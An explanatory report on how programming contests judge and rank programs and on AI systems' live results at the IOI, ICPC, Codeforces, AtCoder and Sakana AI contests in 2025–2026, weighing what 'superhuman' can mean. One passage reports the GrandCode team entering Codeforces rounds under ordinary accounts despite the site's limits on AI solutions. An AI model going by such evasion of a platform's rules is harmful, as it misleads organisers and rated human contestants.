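# Competitive programming contests and ratings as evidence of superhuman coding

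## How does a programming contest judge a program, and what could "superhuman" mean there?

In competitive programming, people write short programs against the clock to solve precisely stated problems, and a computer checks their work. The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) traces its roots to 1970 and held its first championship round in 1977. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a world championship for secondary-school students, began in 1989. Between these yearly events, contestants compete on well-known websites such as Codeforces and the Japanese site AtCoder.

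AI developers use the same contests to measure their systems. In 2022 an AI system placed about average among Codeforces entrants, and in July 2026 one beat every human finalist at the AtCoder World Tour Finals. People often call results like the 2026 one "superhuman coding", but the phrase can mean several different claims, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of what a contest measures.

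### From problem statement to verdict

A contest problem is usually about a page of text. It describes a task, the format of the input and output, the largest input a program may receive, and the time and memory the program may use on each test. It ends with a few sample tests, which are small inputs with their correct outputs.

In a standard exercise, a program receives up to 200,000 whole numbers and a target, and has two seconds to count the pairs that add up to the target. For the list 4, 3, 1, 3, 2 and the target 6, the answer is 2, since 4 + 2 and 3 + 3 both equal 6.

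The obvious program tries every pair. With n numbers there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which for n = 200,000 comes to 19,999,900,000, or about 2 × 10^10. A modern processor gets through very roughly a billion simple steps per second, so a plain loop over all the pairs needs something like twenty seconds. (Instructions that compare eight or more numbers at once can cut this a good deal, which is why setters like a wide margin between the good idea and the bad one.)

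A better program first sorts the numbers, which takes about n log₂ n comparisons, or some 3.5 million here. It then keeps two pointers, one at the smallest number and one at the largest. If the two numbers add up to less than the target, the left pointer moves up, because the smaller number falls short even with the largest remaining partner. If they add up to more, the right pointer moves down, because the larger number overshoots even with the smallest remaining partner. If they hit the target, the program counts the pair and moves both pointers inward, with a little extra bookkeeping for repeated values. The pointers only move toward each other, so this stage takes at most 200,000 steps. The whole job takes a few million steps, several thousand times fewer than brute force, and easily fits the two-second limit.

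With 2,000 numbers instead of 200,000, brute force would need only two million steps and would pass. The problem setter, who writes the problem, its reference solution and its hidden tests, therefore uses the input size to decide which algorithms are fast enough. Small optimizations to the code should matter less. The 2026 IOI rules describe the contest's limits as generous, for example double what the expected solution requires.

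Suppose a contestant submits the brute-force program as a single source file and names a compiler. An automatic system called the judge then compiles the program, tests it and returns a verdict. MikeMirzayanov, the founder of Codeforces, set out the steps in that site's detailed rules. If the file does not compile, the verdict is "compilation error". Otherwise the judge runs the program on one test after another. The program passes a test if it ends normally, stays within the time and memory limits and prints the correct answer. If it fails, the verdict is "time limit exceeded", "memory limit exceeded", "runtime error" (a crash, such as a division by zero) or "wrong answer".

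Most of the tests are hidden from the contestant, and these hidden tests decide whether the submission is accepted. Under NEERC's *Contest Rules*, written for an ICPC regional contest, the samples come first and the other tests run roughly from easier to harder. With tests in this order, the brute-force program would pass the samples and the small tests, then fail the first large one with "time limit exceeded".

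She now submits the sorting program, but it stores the count in a 32-bit integer, which can hold values only up to 2,147,483,647. It still passes the samples. A careful setter, however, will have included a test with 200,000 copies of the number 5 and the target 10, where every pair counts and the correct answer is 19,999,900,000. The counter overflows, and the judge returns "wrong answer". Her third attempt uses a 64-bit counter and passes every test. This kind of failure is common. In the comments under the Codeforces list of frequently asked questions, a puzzled user reports failing the ninth test of a problem, and another replies that the correct answer has ten digits and needs a larger integer type.

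Contests differ in how much feedback they give on a rejected program. NEERC reports the type of error and the number of the test that the program failed. *Judging Notes* describes a system in which a team sees only one verdict covering all the inputs. IOI contestants get a score for each part of a task. For a part they have not fully solved, they also get the reason for failure on one test, but they never see the test itself. The organisers treat it as cheating to use this feedback to work out the test data and then fit a program to it.

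Extra processor cores do not help either. The IOI judge adds up the running times of all threads, so a program that runs two threads for five seconds each has used ten seconds. Under AtCoder's *Rules*, a program's running time is the larger of its real time and its processor time, which has the same effect.

KAN, one of the Codeforces coordinators, says a problem setter must supply a clear statement, a correct solution, the tests, a "validator" program that confirms each test obeys the stated limits, and, where needed, a "checker" program that examines the output. A checker is needed when a problem has several correct answers, such as when any shortest route will do. An accepted program has passed the tests that someone thought to write. This is weaker evidence than a proof of correctness, and how much weaker depends on the quality of the tests.

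### How contests turn verdicts into a ranking

At the ICPC World Finals, teams of three university students share one computer for five hours. A program must pass every hidden test to earn any credit. The team that solves the most problems wins, with all problems counting equally, and ties go to the team with the lowest total time. The time for each solved problem is measured from the start of the contest to the team's first accepted program, plus a penalty for each earlier rejection. Rejected attempts on a problem the team never solves add no time.

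The IOI is an individual contest over two days, with three tasks and five hours each day. Each task is worth 100 points, which the setters divide among subtasks, often the same problem with smaller inputs or simpler conditions. In the pair-counting exercise, brute force would earn the points for a subtask with at most 2,000 numbers. A program's score on a subtask is its lowest score on any test in it, so failing one test normally loses all the subtask's points. If a contestant submits several programs for a task, the best score on each subtask counts. In the example from the IOI rules, one program earns 30 and 10 points on two subtasks, a second earns 0 and 40, and the contestant gets 70, although neither program scored more than 40. A contestant can therefore score well with several partial solutions, which the ICPC format doesn't allow.

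Codeforces runs short rounds, typically two hours with about five problems, and sorts contestants by rating. A rating is a number that represents a contestant's strength, and differences in rating are meant to predict who finishes ahead of whom. Contestants rated 1900 or above are in Division 1, and the rest are in Division 2. There are also two easier divisions and a series of "Educational" rounds. KAN counted 29 rounds for Division 1 in 2025, 31 for Division 2 only, 18 for Division 3, four for Division 4, and 13 Educational rounds.

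In the standard rounds a problem loses value as time passes. According to a tutorial by the Codeforces user djm03178, a problem that starts at x points, solved in minute t of a round of d minutes after w wrong submissions, brings

max(0.3x, x − ⌊120xt / 250d⌋ − 50w)

points. A 1,000-point problem solved after 30 minutes of a two-hour round, with one wrong attempt, is worth 1,000 − 120 − 50 = 830, and it can never fall below 300. During the round the judge uses only a subset of the tests, the "pretests", and runs the full set afterwards, so a solution that looked safe can still fail. Contestants can also attack one another's programs. Someone who has solved a problem and given up the right to resubmit it may read the solutions of others in the same virtual room and propose an input that breaks them, for 100 points if it works and a loss of 50 if it does not. Educational, Division 3 and Division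 4 rounds use a variant of the ICPC rules instead, followed by twelve hours in which anybody may attack any accepted program.

AtCoder holds two kinds of contest. In an algorithm contest, problems have exact answers, so a program is right or wrong, either as a whole or on each subtask. ICPC, IOI and ordinary Codeforces rounds are also algorithm contests. AtCoder offers them at several levels. *Changes to ARC in 2026* (atcoder_official, 2026) set out three versions of the Regular Contest alone, from 120 minutes with six or seven problems to 150 minutes with four or five harder ones. The highest level is the annual final. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* had five tasks worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points. Solving one 2,500-point task therefore earned more than solving a 900 and the 1,500 together, whereas in ICPC a team with two solved problems would rank above a team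 with one.

Contests also break ties differently. Suppose a contestant solves one problem after 30 minutes and another after 90, with one wrong attempt on the second. ICPC adds both times and a 20-minute penalty for the wrong attempt, giving 30 + 90 + 20 = 140 minutes. AtCoder counts only the time of the last success and adds a 5-minute penalty, giving 90 + 5 = 95 minutes.

In a heuristic contest, programs compete for the best score on a problem whose optimal solution is difficult to find, as atcoder_official describes it. The task might be to plan delivery routes for many vans, where any sensible plan is valid and some are shorter than others, but nobody knows which is shortest. Some of these contests last a few hours and others more than a week. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* gave finalists a single problem over two days. The ranking shown during the contest was provisional.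 The final ranking came from running each contestant's last valid submission on new inputs, which guards against programs that suit only the inputs used earlier.

| Contest | What earns credit | Cost of a rejected or repeated submission |
|---|---|---|
| Codeforces, standard round | Problem value, falling with time | 50 points |
| Codeforces, ICPC-style round | Each solved problem counts once | 10 minutes, if solved later |
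| ICPC World Finals | Each solved problem counts once | 20 minutes, if solved later |
| IOI | Best score on each subtask | None, but at most 50 submissions per task |
| AtCoder algorithm final | Fixed points per task | 5 minutes, if solved later |
| AtCoder heuristic final | Quality of the answer | None, but a five-minute wait |

The rule on repeated attempts (right-hand column) is a minor tactical matter for people, who rarely have dozens of different programs to send. It has a much larger effect on a machine's score, because a machine can write hundreds of candidate programs for one problem.

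### Why people who test AI use contests

Finding the sorting idea takes some insight, but the judge can check within seconds whether the resulting program works, and no expert has to read the code. The main attraction of contests is that their problems are hard to solve but solutions are easy to check. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) says that a language model in a contest must devise a new algorithm, reason about complex constraints and produce code that passes hidden tests within the limits. Writing an essay or designing software can be just as hard, but a person has to spend time marking the result, and two markers may disagree.

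Automatic judging is also useful for training. Ficek and colleagues trained one of their models on problems from past contests, giving it a reward of 1 for a program that earned full credit and 0 for any other. Developers can therefore train a model on almost exactly what the contest measures, which is not possible for most programming work. As a result, contest scores may rise faster than performance on other programming tasks.

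Contests also let evaluators rank a system against people who faced the same problems and badly wanted to win. With only a benchmark percentage, it is hard to tell whether a score of 60% is impressive. Evaluators can run a system while the contest is under way (live participation), or give it a past contest and insert its score into the old standings (simulated participation). KAN puts the Codeforces archive at more than 10,000 problems, which is plenty of material for simulation.

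Comparing an AI system with ranked human contestants means little if those contestants had AI write their programs. Codeforces restricted the use of AI in its rated rounds in 2024. Under AtCoder's *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC*, in force since October 2025, contestants in algorithm contests may use generative AI only to translate problem statements. AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* introduced new restrictions for short heuristic contests from 29 August 2026, and AtCoder plans separate human-only and with-AI divisions for the long ones. Organisers cannot supervise thousands of people competing at home, so finals held in one supervised room probably give a more reliable human baseline.

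### Three meanings of "superhuman"

A system might be called superhuman simply for finishing first at one event. Anyone can verify this from the scoreboard, and it is a higher bar than a gold medal. Ficek and colleagues report that roughly the top twelfth of contestants at the IOI receive gold. Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) reports nearly 400 contestants that year, so about thirty would have reached that level. The gold threshold was 361.12 points out of 600, while the winner, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27. But first place at one event is a single result, and performance varies. Xu told reporters that his first day had not gone well and that he came back on the second. Even the strongest people don't win every time. In the Codeforces Blitz Cup, a knockout tournament for highly rated players, the contestant known as tourist won in 2025 and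 Um_nik won in 2026.

A much stronger claim is that a system reliably beats the best humans under matched limits. Showing this takes many contests, of more than one kind, with the best humans competing. Several famous events exclude them by design, since the IOI is for school pupils and the ICPC bars anyone who has already competed in two World Finals. Matching the limits is harder still. Time and number of submissions are easy to equalise, but reference material is harder. IOI contestants may bring no books or notes and risk disqualification for a single attempt to reach the internet, while the older Codeforces rules allowed books, personal notes, prewritten code and web searches. A language model has already been trained on a vast amount of text before it starts, and no contest rule written for people covers that. Computing power also differs. An IOI contestant works alone on one workstation,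 whereas the method of Ficek and colleagues generates up to 200 candidate programs in each round and submits ten of them. Whether that breaks the match is a matter of judgement that the scores can't settle.

"Superhuman" can also mean solving what no human has solved in any amount of time. Algorithm contests can hardly ever show this, because somebody solved each problem before the contest began. The ICPC judges, for instance, solve every World Finals problem beforehand. If no contestant solves a problem, that shows only that they couldn't do it in five hours, and some of them might solve it with more time. A system could win every algorithm contest for a year without meeting this standard, while one that solved an open research problem would meet it even if it lost most contests to good students. Heuristic contests come closer, since nobody knows the best possible score and a program can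 in principle beat anything a person has produced. But beating people who had two days doesn't show that they couldn't have matched the program in two months.

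## How have AI systems done in live contests against people?

In mid-2025 an OpenAI system outscored all but five of the 330 contestants at the IOI. A year later another OpenAI system scored almost twice as many points in AtCoder's algorithm final as the best of the twelve human finalists. Both systems competed live, so the developers had no published solutions to the problems to train on.

Contest organisers supervised some AI systems much more closely than others. At some events the organisers supplied the problems and judged the programs themselves, while at others the developers ran everything and reported the result.

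### The 2025 olympiad

AI companies came to the 2025 IOI in Sucre, Bolivia, through sponsorship talks. According to the International Committee's minutes (IOI, 2025), the president told the committee only shortly before the contest that companies had received invitations since its last meeting in March. Nobody had signed an agreement, and only the one company competing on site had a protocol to follow.

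The committee then set rules for two kinds of entry. On-site entrants worked at the venue, where staff could check that a system had no internet access and no meaningful human help. Online entrants worked elsewhere, began an hour after the contestants and were on the "honour system". If they announced a result, they had to say that nobody had monitored their run for human involvement, but they could say they had kept to the contestants' time and submission limits. All companies had to wait a week after the closing ceremony before publishing anything, so that the students would get the headlines first.

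At that point the committee knew of two remote companies. By the eve of the first contest day there were four, plus the one on site, according to IOI's *General Assembly Minutes of the Meetings* (2025). The president told delegates that the extent of human intervention "could not be guaranteed" for the remote entrants.

OpenAI's system competed online and ranked sixth overall, ahead of every other AI entrant, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* (2025), which drew on the company's announcement. The system had the same limits as the contestants, five hours a day and 50 submissions per task. In earlier years OpenAI had trained a model specially for the olympiad, but this time it used several general-purpose models together instead. The year before, an OpenAI system had finished in the 49th percentile and just missed a bronze medal.

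The score is probably accurate. The IOI's technical committee had given the olympiad's grading system an interface for AI entrants, so the points and the submission count should come from the IOI's own records. But the IOI couldn't check whether a person had helped, for instance by choosing the more promising of two programs, though nothing in the minutes suggests that anyone did.

The IOI's scientific committee recommended that the olympiad officially accept only on-site results in future, to rule out human help and leaked tasks. In a discussion group, delegates voted 32 to 1 in favour of an AI contest, and there was a strong push to keep it on site. Many were angry about the secrecy, and some asked how much the companies were paying. The treasurer called the sums substantial but said the exact figures were part of private sponsorship agreements. OpenAI was one of the olympiad's new sponsors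 that year. Its sponsorship is a reason to give more weight to runs that independent staff have watched, though it doesn't make OpenAI's result wrong.

### The 2025 ICPC World Finals

The next big contest was the ICPC World Finals in Baku, Azerbaijan, on 4 September 2025, where 139 university teams had five hours for twelve problems. The best university team solved eleven. OpenAI's system solved all twelve, and an advanced version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten. Neither system was part of the official standings.

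Willison (2025) collected statements from OpenAI's staff about how their run worked. The system received the problems in the same PDF as the students. Two models, GPT-5 and an unreleased experimental one, wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. The models could compile and run code in a closed environment but had no internet access. The first submission was correct for eleven problems. The twelfth took nine submissions, and the experimental model solved it.

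Under ICPC rules, the eight rejections would have added 160 minutes to OpenAI's total time but wouldn't have affected its place, because no team had solved as many problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports that the submissions went straight to an official ICPC judge, which evaluated them in parallel with the students' programs.

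OpenAI submitted only 20 programs for its twelve problems, so it didn't win by making a large number of guesses. The team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which came eighth, also submitted 20 and solved nine (ICPC, 2025). However, the number of submissions leaves out any programs the models wrote and discarded beforehand. Students discard failed drafts too, but far fewer.

*Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) is Google's own account of its system's performance. Several Gemini agents each proposed a solution, ran code and tests, and then improved their work based on all the attempts. The system competed remotely under the organisers' guidance and started ten minutes after the students. It solved eight problems in its first 45 minutes, compared with three for MIT, and two more within three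 hours. Its ten solutions, with a combined time of 677 minutes, would have placed it second.

Part of this speed comes from the format. A team of three shares one computer and can type only one program at a time, while a company can run a copy of its system on every problem at once. The number of problems solved is therefore a fairer comparison than the time, and Gemini's ten was a strong result. Only the top four teams receive gold medals, and in 2025 nine problems were enough for fourth place. The team in thirteenth place also solved nine but received no medal because it had taken longer.

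Gemini also solved Problem C, which no university team did. The task was to find the settings for a network of ducts that would fill every connected reservoir with liquid as quickly as possible. Each duct can be open, closed or partly open, so there are infinitely many possible settings.

Lin and Cheng explain the solution in words, but it is easier to follow in symbols. Write f_i(x) for the speed at which reservoir i fills under the settings x. The slowest reservoir determines when the job is done, so the program has to make the smallest f_i(x) as large as possible. Gemini gave each reservoir a priority p_i, where the priorities are never negative and add up to 1. The minimax theorem, a classic result from game theory, then allows the problem to be turned around:

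max over x of (min over i of f_i(x)) = min over p of (max over x of Σ p_i f_i(x))

The right-hand side is much easier to compute. Once the priorities are fixed, dynamic programming, which builds a solution from the solutions to smaller parts, finds the best settings. The program must then find the priorities that make this best value lowest. The value is a bowl-shaped function of the priorities, so the program can use ternary search. It compares two points inside an interval, discards the end of the interval next to the higher point, and repeats until it closes in on the bottom. If there are several priorities, it runs one search inside another.

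The students' failure on problem C shows that it put very good students off, but not how many of them could have solved it with a free afternoon. The teams ranked seventh to thirteenth each solved nine of the other problems, and the scoreboard shows that none of them submitted a program for C. In a five-hour contest, it makes sense to skip a problem that looks time-consuming.

The two companies also worked under different arrangements, so their results of twelve and ten are not strictly comparable. In the discussion under a Codeforces post by jonathanirvings, users quote ICPC's description of the OpenAI run as "under ICPC oversight" and a remark that OpenAI's team was "not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment", since it used a special AI environment connected to the contest's local judge. One user wondered what the oversight had involved. In Google's case, Lin and Cheng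 state that ICPC confirmed the submitted solutions but did not validate the system, the process or the underlying model.

Some users in the same discussion doubted OpenAI's whole account, partly because it credits GPT-5, a publicly available model, with eleven of the problems. One complained that the public version had recently spent more than 40 minutes failing to solve the first problem of a Division 1 round. This is only one anecdote, and it is compatible with OpenAI's account, because the same model can do much better when its developer gives it more computing power and a second model to choose among its answers.

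### GrandCode's three Codeforces rounds

Both of these events excluded many of the strongest adult programmers. Codeforces rounds are open to them, and in March 2026 an AI system called GrandCode took first place in three rounds within nine days. In *GrandCode*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe the system as the first AI to consistently beat all human participants in live contests.

GrandCode consists of several models built on Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A small model first proposes a conjecture about the problem, such as a formula for the answer, and a slow but reliable brute-force program checks it on small inputs. The main model then writes solutions using the conjectures that passed. Another model writes test inputs meant to break those solutions, and the system submits a program only once it has passed them all. If this process doesn't solve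 a problem, GrandCode keeps training during the contest, adjusting a small set of extra parameters for that one problem. It can also search the web, with a filter meant to keep it from finding the problem's answer.

| Round | Open to | Problems | Finish time | Separate score | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1087, 21 March | Division 2 | 6 | 51 min of 120 | 9,269 | 8,334 |
| 1088, 28 March | Divisions 1 and 2 | 9 | 101 min of 150 | 16,511 | 15,008 |
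| 1089, 29 March | Division 2 | 7 | 57 min of 135 | 11,596 | 9,506 |

Li and colleagues have two scores because of how they entered. Codeforces restricts AI-generated solutions and may remove accounts it suspects of using them, and it scrutinizes accounts near the top of the standings most closely. The team took part under ordinary user names. They submitted each solution separately as soon as it was ready, and the separate score is the sum of the points. They also submitted the full set from a single account, but waited until the human contestants had nearly finished. Problems lose value over time, so this joint score is lower, but it still ranked first in each round.

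Neither number is quite what a normal contestant would have scored. The deliberate delay lowered the joint score, but the team acknowledges that splitting up the submissions can hide penalties for rejected programs. It considers this effect small because GrandCode needed at most four attempts on any problem.

The Codeforces scoring formula mostly supports this. In a two-hour round, a 3,000-point problem loses 12 points a minute, so a 50-point penalty equals about four minutes' delay. On a 500-point problem, the same penalty equals 25 minutes' delay, but three such penalties still add up to only 150 points, which is small compared with total scores of 8,000 and more.

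Who competed is a bigger problem for the claim. Two of the three rounds were Division 2 rounds with no Division 1 round alongside, and Codeforces counts such rounds only toward the ratings of contestants below 2100. Stronger players had no rating at stake, if they took part at all. Only Round 1088 was designed to include the best players, so the evidence that GrandCode beats the strongest humans comes from a single round. Three rounds are also weak evidence for "consistently", particularly when the developers chose which rounds to enter and report.

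GrandCode solved all 22 problems in the live rounds, a higher success rate than in its offline tests. On the team's own benchmark, it solved 85 of 100 problems, including 15 of the 20 hardest. The live problems may have been easier on average, as Division 2 problems tend to be. Feedback from the real judge will have helped too. In a separate test on 50 Codeforces problems, solutions that passed GrandCode's own tests also passed the official ones in 48 cases, and GrandCode solved the other two only after learning from rejected submissions.

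No organiser supervised any of this. The evidence is the public standings and the team's screenshots of them, which are good evidence that the programs passed but poor evidence of how they were written.

### AtCoder's 2026 algorithm final

Unlike GrandCode's rounds, the AtCoder World Tour Finals in July 2026 had the organisers' consent and an elite field in one room. AtCoder announced an exhibition match, "Human vs. AI", between the finalists and an OpenAI agent. Any finalist who beat the agent and won the contest would receive 600,000 yen on top of the first prize of one million yen. OpenAI sponsored the event.

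An OpenAI system competed against twelve of the world's best programmers in a seven-hour AtCoder contest, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). A year earlier, OpenAI's models hadn't been good enough to enter this division. The system solved all five problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reported that it scored 8,300 points and the best human (user name tour1st) scored 4,300.

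Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said during the livestream that the system had usually solved every problem in under an hour in tests on earlier contests. It solved problems A, B and C at a similar pace. D and E were harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen. After two hours, the system had made several failed attempts at them, and no human had solved more than one problem. The system solved D after about three hours and E some time later.

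Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, followed the match closely. He had beaten an OpenAI model in AtCoder's heuristic final the year before. He observed that the AI used to either find a solution quickly or stay completely helpless, but can now be stuck on a problem for hours and still solve it.

No finalist solved C or E, though the system solved C early on. The other three problems were worth 900, 900 and 2,500 points, so tour1st must have solved all three to score 4,300. These included D, one of the two problems that had held the system up for hours. People and the system evidently found different problems difficult, which a headline about a single problem, such as Problem C in Baku, can obscure.

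Psyho also said that problems in this contest require a lot of thought and relatively little code. A machine's faster typing is therefore only a small advantage in a seven-hour contest. The system had no internet access, so it could not look anything up. Minaiev described it as a model comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release, with a little extra software for using more computing power on each problem. He said OpenAI's models could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier.

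This is the most convincing live result in algorithm contests. The organisers had agreed to it in advance, the problems were new and exceptionally hard, the human contestants were the right comparison, and the margin was two problems. But it was one contest with five problems, and the description of the system comes from OpenAI. At the award ceremony, the organisers gave the company two "humanity surrenders" awards, one for this result and one for its win in that week's heuristic final.

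### The results together

The IOI took longer to decide whether it wanted such a match. In February 2026 its president intended to hold an AI contest at that year's olympiad in Tashkent, but the secretary pointed out that the International Committee had not agreed to one. According to IOI's *Minutes of 9 February to 13 February Meetings* (2026), the committee set up a working group, and one member wanted a clear plan by June. It is unclear whether an official AI contest took place.

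Nvidia ran its own system during the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). Ficek and colleagues report a score of 535.4 out of 600, above the winner's 498.27. They followed the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions, but the IOI did not supervise the run. It is unclear whether any company ran a system live at the 2026 ICPC World Finals.

The table lists the live results since mid-2025, including the two heuristic finals.

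| Contest | System | AI result | Best human result | Status and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder heuristic final 2025 | OpenAI | 2nd | 1st (Psyho) | Ten hours, no human help |
| IOI 2025 | OpenAI | Would rank 6th | Five contestants ahead | Online entry on the honour system; at most 50 submissions per task |
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | OpenAI | 12 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 | Outside the standings; special environment on the ICPC judge; no internet; 20 submissions |
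| ICPC World Finals 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 10 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 | Outside the standings; remote, with organisers' guidance; 17 submissions, by a Codeforces user's count |
| Codeforces Round 1087 (Div. 2) | GrandCode | 1st | 2nd | Ordinary account, unsupervised; web search; up to 4 attempts per problem |
| Codeforces Round 1088 (Div. 1 + 2) | GrandCode | 1st | 2nd | As in Round 1087 |
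| Codeforces Round 1089 (Div. 2) | GrandCode | 1st | 2nd | As in Round 1087 |
| AtCoder heuristic final 2026 | OpenAI | 1st | 2nd | Two days |
| AtCoder algorithm final 2026 | OpenAI | 5 of 5 problems, 8,300 points | 3 of 5, 4,300 points | Exhibition match hosted by AtCoder; no internet |
| IOI 2026 | Nvidia | 535.4 of 600 points | 498.27 | Unofficial and unsupervised; at most 50 submissions per task |

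## What happened in contests that have no perfect answer?

OpenAI's system lost AtCoder's heuristic final in 2025 and won it in 2026. Nobody finishes the problem in a heuristic contest, so contestants keep improving and resubmitting their programs until time runs out.

### A task with a hundred robots

The problem from the 2025 final, AtCoder's *Group Commands and Wall Planning*, is a good example. A program receives a 30 × 30 grid with 10 to 100 robots, each with its own destination. It has two seconds to plan how to get them all there in as few operations as possible. One operation moves a single robot by one cell, or tells a group of robots to move one cell in the same direction. Walls and other robots block the way. Before the first move, the program sorts the robots into groups and may add walls anywhere.

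A simple program moves each robot separately along a short path. Starting points and destinations are random, so a robot has about 20 cells to travel on average, and 100 robots need roughly 2,000 operations. A better program moves several robots with one operation. Suppose one robot must go three cells to the right and another, in a different row, must go five. Moving them separately takes eight operations. Five are enough if the program groups the two robots and adds a wall just past the first robot's destination, because the wall holds the first robot in place while the second keeps going. But the next operation on the group may push the first robot off its destination. With 100 robots, almost every choice of group, wall or operation affects all the others.

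Standard methods for puzzles like this include greedy algorithms and beam search. A greedy algorithm builds a plan step by step, always taking the step that looks best at that moment. Beam search also builds step by step but keeps many unfinished plans at once, say the best 1,000. It extends each in several ways and again keeps the best 1,000, so it can still pursue a step that looks slightly worse at first.

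Simulated annealing starts from a complete plan and tries small random changes. It keeps every change that improves the plan. If a change makes the plan worse by an amount Δ, it keeps the change with probability

e^(−Δ/T)

where T, the "temperature", starts high and gradually falls. At T = 10, a change that costs ten extra operations has a 37% chance of surviving. At T = 2 its chance is below 1%. Early on, the program can therefore escape from a local optimum, a mediocre plan that no single small change would improve. Later it accepts almost nothing but improvements.

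Results depend on which kinds of change the program tries and how many it can try in two seconds. In a short interview in AtCoder's *Heuristic Finalists* (2026), the contestant bowwowforeach names "simulated annealing speed-up battles" as a favourite kind of problem.

AtCoder also gives contestants the program that generates the random inputs, so they can score their own work as often as they like without submitting it and see at once whether the latest version beats the previous one. In an algorithm contest, a contestant may not learn that a program is wrong until the judge rejects it. Heuristic contests therefore suit a machine that can write and test hundreds of versions.

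### An earlier step with people and a model together

Veličković, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Amplifying human performance in combinatorial competitive programming*, made use of this at Google DeepMind. They took old problems from Hash Code, a four-hour contest that Google used to run for teams of two to four people. For each problem, they wrote a greedy program by hand but left its scoring function, which rates each possible next step, to an AI method called FunSearch. FunSearch has a language model alter the function, runs the altered program, and gives the best versions back to the model to alter again.

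In the 2018 problem, a fleet of self-driving cars has to serve a list of ride orders, each with an earliest start and a latest finish. The researchers' own scoring function picked the first ride that a car could make, and it earned 3,528,556 points on one of the inputs. After two hours, FunSearch had a version that earned 11,739,630. This version allowed a car to arrive early and wait, which the original had needlessly ruled out, and it picked the ride with the earliest possible pickup.

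A longer run reached 12,296,845 points with a much messier function. One line does nothing because the model wrote a comparison where it evidently should have added 2,000 points. The code under a comment about sorting the rides by distance only reverses their order. Heuristic contests don't penalize such flaws, which would make the code harder to maintain.

With unlimited time, the programs that combined human-written code with FunSearch's reached the top 1% of teams in all eight Hash Code qualification rounds from 2015 to 2022, and beat the best team in five. If FunSearch had been limited to two hours, leaving people two hours to write their part, the programs would still have reached the final in all but two years. These were simulated results on old problems, and the model may have seen Hash Code solutions in training. Veličković and colleagues think it unlikely that the model recalled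 the answers, since most of the good functions took at least 10 to 30 successive improvements. But people had decided how each program would approach its problem.

### The 2025 final

In July 2025 an OpenAI model did the whole job by itself in a ten-hour contest in Tokyo. AtCoder had invited twelve of the world's best heuristic programmers to work on the robot problem. Reports differ on how many played, with Understanding AI reporting that Psyho beat eleven other people and heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) giving the number as ten. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025) set the usual five-minute wait between submissions, which allows about 120 in ten hours.

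According to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*, the model started strongly, briefly lost the lead and won it back. Psyho, a former OpenAI employee, overtook it at the last moment. He was exhausted by then. ITC.ua's *Humans are still better* (2025) quotes a post in which he guessed that he had slept ten hours in three days.

Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) gives the final scores as 1,812,272,558,909 points for Psyho and 1,654,675,725,406 for OpenAI's model, a margin of about 9.5%. The huge numbers come from the scoring rule. A program's cost on a test is the number of operations it uses, plus 100 for every cell by which a robot misses its destination. Its score on that test is then

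10⁹ × (lowest cost any contestant achieved) / (its own cost)

and the final ranking adds up the scores from 2,000 tests. The highest possible total is therefore two trillion. Psyho earned 90.6% of it and OpenAI's model 82.7%. Even Psyho was some way from having the best result on every test, which would have earned him the full two trillion.

LiFO's *Humanity won* (2025) reports that the margin grew from an initial 5.5% to a final 9.5%. This is probably because the standings shown during the contest used only 50 tests, so a few unusual grids could shift them noticeably.

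### ALE-Agent

Five months later, Sakana AI, a much smaller Japanese company, achieved the first known AI victory in a large heuristic contest. It had worked with AtCoder on ALE-Bench, a benchmark made of 40 past heuristic contests. Each system gets the problem statement, tools for running and displaying its solutions, and software that calculates where its score would have ranked among the original contestants. *ALE-Bench* (2025) lists short contests of four to six hours and long ones of roughly eight to fifteen days.

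Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports the first results. Leading models that refined their own solutions for four hours did about as well as the middle of the human field. The company's ALE-Agent, which combined Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with written advice on common techniques and a search over many candidate programs, reached the top 6.8%. With AtCoder's permission, the agent also entered two live four-hour contests, each with more than 1,000 people, and placed 154th and 21st.

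Sakana AI attributed the 21st place partly to speed. In four hours a person might revise a program a dozen times, while the AI made about 100 revisions and the agent generated hundreds or thousands of candidate programs. The agent did worse in two-week contests and on problems that didn't suit simulated annealing. Sometimes it failed to fix a bug, or kept exceeding the time limit because it had misjudged how slow its code was.

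ALE-Agent won AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 on 14 December 2025, against 804 participants. The problem involved machines that make apples, machines that make those machines, and so on. Programs had to choose which machines to upgrade, and in what order, over 500 steps. A machine that builds other machines adds no apples at first but many later, which the agent compared to compound interest in its notes.

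Sakana AI reports that the agent made its first submission after two hours and immediately took first place. It then traded the lead with a contestant, yosupo, before retaking it after about two and a half hours and keeping it. By then the agent ran on two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It called them 4,773 times, about 20 times a minute, and the run cost about $1,300.

The setters had expected contestants to choose a broad plan first and then polish its details. Small changes can hardly ever turn one broad plan into another, so a program that polishes too early gets stuck. ALE-Agent instead included some very large changes in its simulated annealing, in which a greedy method rebuilt a big part of the plan at once. The greedy method also counted machines' future output before they were running, so it didn't neglect slow investments.

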